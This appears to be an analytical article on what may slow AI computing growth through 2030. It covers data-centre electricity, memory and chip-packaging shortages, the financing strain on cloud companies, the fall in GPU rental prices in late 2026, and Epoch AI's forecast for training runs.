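Memory is already slowing the growth of AI computing, and the shortage will probably last until at least the end of 2027. Electricity takes longest to add, so it is likely to be the tightest limit by around 2030. Money could run short before either date, because lenders can change their minds within weeks. The price of renting chips fell in November 2026, which was a first hint of trouble. Any of these shortages would slow growth rather than stop it.

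### Electricity

The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that data centres will use about 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from 485 in 2025. Their average demand would rise from 55 to 108 gigawatts, and they would use around 3% of the world's electricity in 2030. AI-focused data centres would triple their electricity use over the same period, growing 25% a year, half their growth rate in 2025.

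If chips also became 40% more energy-efficient each year, as the best ones have over the long run, AI computing would grow about 1.75-fold a year. That would be much slower than the 2.6-fold growth Epoch AI measured in the year to November 2026. But if better software kept tripling the amount of AI work of a given quality that the same computing can do each year, that output would still grow about fivefold a year.

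The agency had projected almost the same total in 2025. According to *The IEA Weighs in*, a commentary by a reviewer of the 2025 report, the only significant revision was to scale back the agency's fastest-growth scenario for the next few years because of physical limits on construction.

AI companies are short of equipment to deliver power to particular sites, rather than of electricity itself. Developers wait two to three years for a transformer and about five for a gas turbine, so a turbine ordered today would arrive at the end of 2031. Data centres account for less than 10% of the growth in global electricity demand that the agency expects by 2030. Energy makes up only about a fifth of the investment they require, so AI companies can afford to pay more for it.

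In 2021 the average wait for a turbine was only about two years, according to the research company Wood Mackenzie. The company expects waits to start shortening by 2027 as manufacturers expand, but it doesn't expect this to add much to the power supply before 2030.

Grid connections are also slow. In 2025 the IEA estimated that grid constraints could delay about 20% of the data-centre capacity planned by 2030. If computing grows 2.6-fold a year, having 20% less capacity than planned sets it back by only about three months.

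Some developers are avoiding the grid by building their own gas plants. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, puts the US pipeline of such projects at 47 gigawatts, but only about a fifth have started clearing land or building. A data centre without a grid connection also needs spare generators. The IEA calculates that developers must therefore install 30% to 70% more capacity than they use, and much of the equipment would come from the same backlogged factories.

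Electricity demand is harder to project than supply. Replacing every conventional web search with a simple AI text query would take less than 4 terawatt-hours a year, under 1% of what data centres use now. Agents and video generation can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request, so the projection depends heavily on how quickly people adopt them.

### Memory

The shortage of high-bandwidth memory developed in the six months before the IEA's 2026 report, and the agency expects it to last through at least 2027. Micron, one of the three main makers, told investors in 2024 that high-bandwidth memory needs about three times as much silicon wafer per gigabyte as ordinary memory. A factory that switches to high-bandwidth memory therefore produces fewer gigabytes in total, and ordinary memory becomes scarcer too.

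SemiAnalysis reported in 2026 that memory prices had risen sixfold in a year. If memory had been a tenth of a server's cost, the increase alone would make the server 50% more expensive.

Buyers wait one to two years for high-end memory, less than half the wait for a turbine. But manufacturers are wary of adding capacity they may not need later, and *The IEA Weighs in* predicts that they will expand existing factories modestly rather than build many new ones.

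Better software can relieve a memory shortage more directly than the others. In the earlier example of a 100-billion-parameter model, a GB200 chip had room for only two users with long contexts. If the model's KV cache were as compact as DeepSeek's, the same space would hold more than 900, and the chip's speed would become the limit. Shrinking the cache this way helps only providers that still use large ones.

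### Chips

Advanced packaging joins a processor to its stacks of memory on a shared base with thousands of fine connections. Kauf lists it among the current bottlenecks. The scarcest part limits output, so a manufacturer with enough processors for 2 million chips, packaging for 1.8 million and memory for 1.5 million can ship only 1.5 million.

Even so, chip output is growing quickly. *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026) cites a June JPMorgan estimate that AI chip shipments would rise from 10.1 million in 2025 to 16.3 million in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027. Each new generation also does more work per chip, so total computing power should grow faster than shipments.

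These shipments are hard to reconcile with the electricity projection. In 2025, data centres' electricity use rose by about 70 terawatt-hours (TWh). If the annual increase grew in proportion to chip shipments, it would be about 115 TWh in 2026 and 160 TWh in 2027. Those two years would account for nearly 60% of the increase the IEA expects by 2030.

The comparison is rough, because some new chips will replace old ones and not all of the growth in 2025 came from AI. But unless the projection is too low, chips could soon arrive faster than data centres can power them. 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026) describes the same risk for Nvidia, whose sales would suffer if customers had nowhere to install what they bought.

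### Money

Capital spending by the largest technology companies, mostly on data centres, passed $400 billion in 2025. The IEA expected it to rise 75% in 2026, to more than $700 billion. Five companies now invest more than the world does in oil and gas production.

The companies would need about $170 billion a year, on top of the cost of electricity and staff, to repay $700 billion over five years at 7% interest. The real figure is somewhat lower because buildings last longer than five years. Another year of investment at the same level would add the same amount to the annual repayments.

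It is hard to say how much AI revenue these companies have to set against this, because some of it comes through better advertising or more expensive office software. The IEA reports that revenue at major model providers rose about fivefold in a year. Some contracts are also very large. Anthropic is due to pay SpaceX $3.1 billion a month for computing from December 2026, once all the capacity is available, and Google pays it $920 million, according to IT之家's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026).

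Anthropic's contract is worth about $37 billion a year, but from early 2027 it can be ended on 90 days' notice. Anthropic has to cover the payments with money from its customers or investors, so adding the payments to Anthropic's sales would count some of the same money twice.

The IEA concludes that data-centre investment has outgrown what companies can fund themselves, so it depends increasingly on capital markets. Smaller cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips are the most exposed. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that CoreWeave, one of the largest of these, pays 7% interest on 96% of its debt because its customers have top credit ratings. Investors buying its ordinary bonds now want 15% to 16%. Paying that rate instead of 7% would raise the yearly repayments on a five-year loan by about a quarter.

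Many of these loans depend on a backstop, a promise by a large, creditworthy company to pay if the borrower's customers don't. SemiAnalysis warns that lending will stop once the large companies can't back more deals, unless lenders change their approach. Nvidia has also promised up to $118 billion in guarantees for its cloud customers, according to 中财网. If demand fell, Nvidia could lose sales and have to pay its customers' debts at the same time.

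### Chip rents in 2026

Rental prices for AI chips show whether chips already running are scarce, and they rose steeply for most of 2026. The table gives the price per chip per hour and the publisher of each index. The last three starting prices are calculated from the reported falls. The H200 is a version of Nvidia's H100 with more memory, and the B200 and B300 are from the newer Blackwell generation.

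| Chip | Publisher | From | To | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract | SemiAnalysis | $1.70 (October 2025) | $2.35 (March 2026) | +38% |
| B200 | Ornn | $2.31 (early March) | $4.95 (late April) | +114% |
| B200 | Ornn | $6.38 (early September) | $8.92 (early December) | +40% |
| B200 | SemiAnalysis | $5.52 (early September) | $6.62 (early December) | +20% |
| B200 | Ornn | $9.95 (8 November) | $9.07 (late November) | −9% |
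| H200 | Ornn | $7.77 (11 November) | $6.53 (late November) | −16% |
| B300 | Ornn | $14.30 (mid-October) | $10.87 (late November) | −24% |

The H100 figures come from SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, which found that on-demand chips of every type were sold out in early 2026. Ornn's spring prices come from Tunguz, the September and December prices from Сизов's *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (2026), and the late price falls from SpaceX资讯's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (2026). Ornn tracks actual transactions, while SemiAnalysis' index combines short-term and contract prices (*GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*), which may be why SemiAnalysis' figures are lower and steadier.

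In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden excess of supply. Rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen 30% to 40% within weeks, according to 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), which summarises the report. The head of Featherless AI, an AI company, said he had signed three- to five-year leases at 20% below October's average.

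SpaceX also cut its price for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, roughly what its largest customers already paid. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200 chips from SpaceX, which is offering them from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market rate at the time.

Other evidence suggests that chips remain scarce. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said that rents were rising for large clusters with fast connections and falling for clusters of fewer than 5,000 chips that didn't need such connections. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise* (2026) also quotes Gavin Baker, an early investor in Nvidia, who said companies looking for at least 1,024 chips couldn't find enough even when they offered more than November's prices. Both men benefit from high prices, so their claims are weak evidence without figures.

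But published rental prices don't show a collapse either. In the week to 28 November, they rose 4.7% for the B200, 2.1% for the H100 and 14.7% for the H200, and fell another 5.7% for the B300, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The article doesn't name the index's publisher.

Rents could still fall a long way before owners stopped making a profit. 中财网 reports that renting out a B200 at $8.92 an hour recovers its cost in about nine months, which implies a cost of nearly $59,000 if the chip is always rented. If the rent fell 40%, recovering that cost would take 15 months, though electricity, the building and idle hours would make it longer.

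### Why did rents fall?

A US rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, which freed some of those chips for other customers. Ornn's head of markets told TechCrunch that on-demand rents had dipped once, when the rule came in. The chief executive of General Compute, a small cloud company, estimated that the rule might return a gigawatt of computing to the market, which he thought was too little to cause a serious glut. A gigawatt is about 3% of AI data centres' capacity at the end of 2025.

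The rule probably didn't start the decline. B300 rents peaked in mid-October, and B200 and H200 rents had both peaked by 11 November. Traders may have expected the rule, but the B300's peak came about five weeks before it took effect.

Some companies had also rented more chips than they needed. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* cites brokers who say AI start-ups are quietly trying to transfer their leases to others. In July, when Meta considered leasing out computing capacity, critics called it a sign of overbuilding. ARPU replied that rents were still rising, but that argument weakened in November.

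A third explanation is that customers need fewer chips because inference has become more efficient. SemiAnalysis reported that, on demanding work, Blackwell chips could generate 30 times as many tokens a second as the previous generation had a year earlier. If use doesn't grow enough to absorb such gains, some chips become surplus. Business spending on tokens barely grew between August and October, according to Ramp, though by mid-November it was up 12% month on month.

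The difference between small and large clusters fits this explanation. A provider can run a model on a few dozen chips, but training the largest models takes many thousands with fast connections, so weaker demand for inference chips would lower rents for small clusters first. Start-ups transferring unwanted leases to others would have the same effect, so it isn't possible to tell from the rents how much efficiency contributed.

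However, efficiency has not clearly outpaced chip rents. Between late August and late November, B200 rents rose 48% while the average price of Anthropic's tokens fell by about half. A company selling tokens at that average price would have had to sell 2.9 times as many per chip to keep rent at the same share of revenue. Part of the price drop probably came from more cached input. The rest would have reduced margins, which gives companies a reason to resist higher rents.

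财联社 also blames higher borrowing costs and delays in building data centres. These delays could leave new servers unsold, but they should raise rents on chips already running, because fewer competing chips can come online. Falling rents therefore point to more supply, weaker demand or less money, rather than a shortage of electricity.

Rents on the longer contracts fell most, which suggests that customers expect computing to get cheaper. Nvidia's next chips arrive in large numbers in 2027, and few companies want to lock in today's rents for years if better chips are coming. Rents on long contracts could therefore fall even if demand for AI stayed strong.

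Many cloud companies use their chips as security for loans, so if rents fall, the chips are worth less and lenders offer less against them. SpaceX资讯 reports that CoreWeave's bonds fell to record lows and that the financing arm of Hewlett Packard Enterprise won't lend to specialist AI cloud start-ups. A modest surplus could therefore cut investment sharply, even while the largest companies still wanted more computing.

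Opinions about 2027 differ widely. A senior trader at Goldman Sachs considers oversupply a bigger medium-term risk than electricity or permits, while Dell's chief operating officer expects demand to exceed supply by more than it did in 2026. SemiAnalysis thinks new Blackwell projects are still profitable at SpaceX's lower prices. A few weeks of falling chip rents can't show which view is right, especially after a year in which the same chips became several times more expensive.

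### Epoch AI's forecast for 2030

In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined whether training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year. It estimated the largest run that each constraint would allow by 2030:

| Constraint | Largest training run, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Electricity | 2 × 10^29 |
| Chip production | 9 × 10^29 |
| Training data | 2 × 10^30 |
| Time for data to pass through the model | 3 × 10^31 |

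Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's, would probably be feasible. It expected electricity to be the tightest limit, followed by chips. It had already identified packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the main obstacles to making more chips.

The largest known training runs at first kept pace with fourfold annual growth. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. At that growth rate, the largest run would have reached 5 × 10^26 FLOP by July 2025, almost exactly what Grok 4 took, and would reach 2 × 10^29 in late 2029. But by mid-2026, when the trend implied a run about four times the size of Grok 4's, Epoch AI knew of none larger than Grok 4's. Developers disclose little about training, so this could mean either slower growth or more secrecy.

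Electricity for AI has grown nearly fast enough. Epoch AI expected the 2030 training run to need about 6 gigawatts, some 200 times as much as Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. Reaching that level requires growth of about 2.4-fold a year. The IEA's satellite tracking shows that the capacity of advanced AI data centres more than tripled in 18 months, or grew at least 2.1-fold a year. This is the total capacity of many sites, not the power available to a single run, but developers can spread a run across several sites.

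Chip production looks likely to limit growth less than electricity, as Epoch AI predicted. Epoch expected one developer to have the equivalent of about 100 million H100 chips for the largest training run in 2030. If the average AI chip shipped in 2027 did as much work as three H100s, that year's output alone would equal 70 million H100s, though many companies would share it.

The forecast is less informative about inference, which now uses more energy than training, according to *The IEA Weighs in*. A developer planning a giant training run has to take chips away from serving paying customers or rent more. If each chip used 2 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, a 6-gigawatt run would occupy 3 million chips. Using them for six months at $5 per chip per hour would cost about $66 billion. That is less than a tenth of what the largest technology companies were expected to invest in 2026,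 so they could afford it if investors still believed the resulting model would earn the money back.
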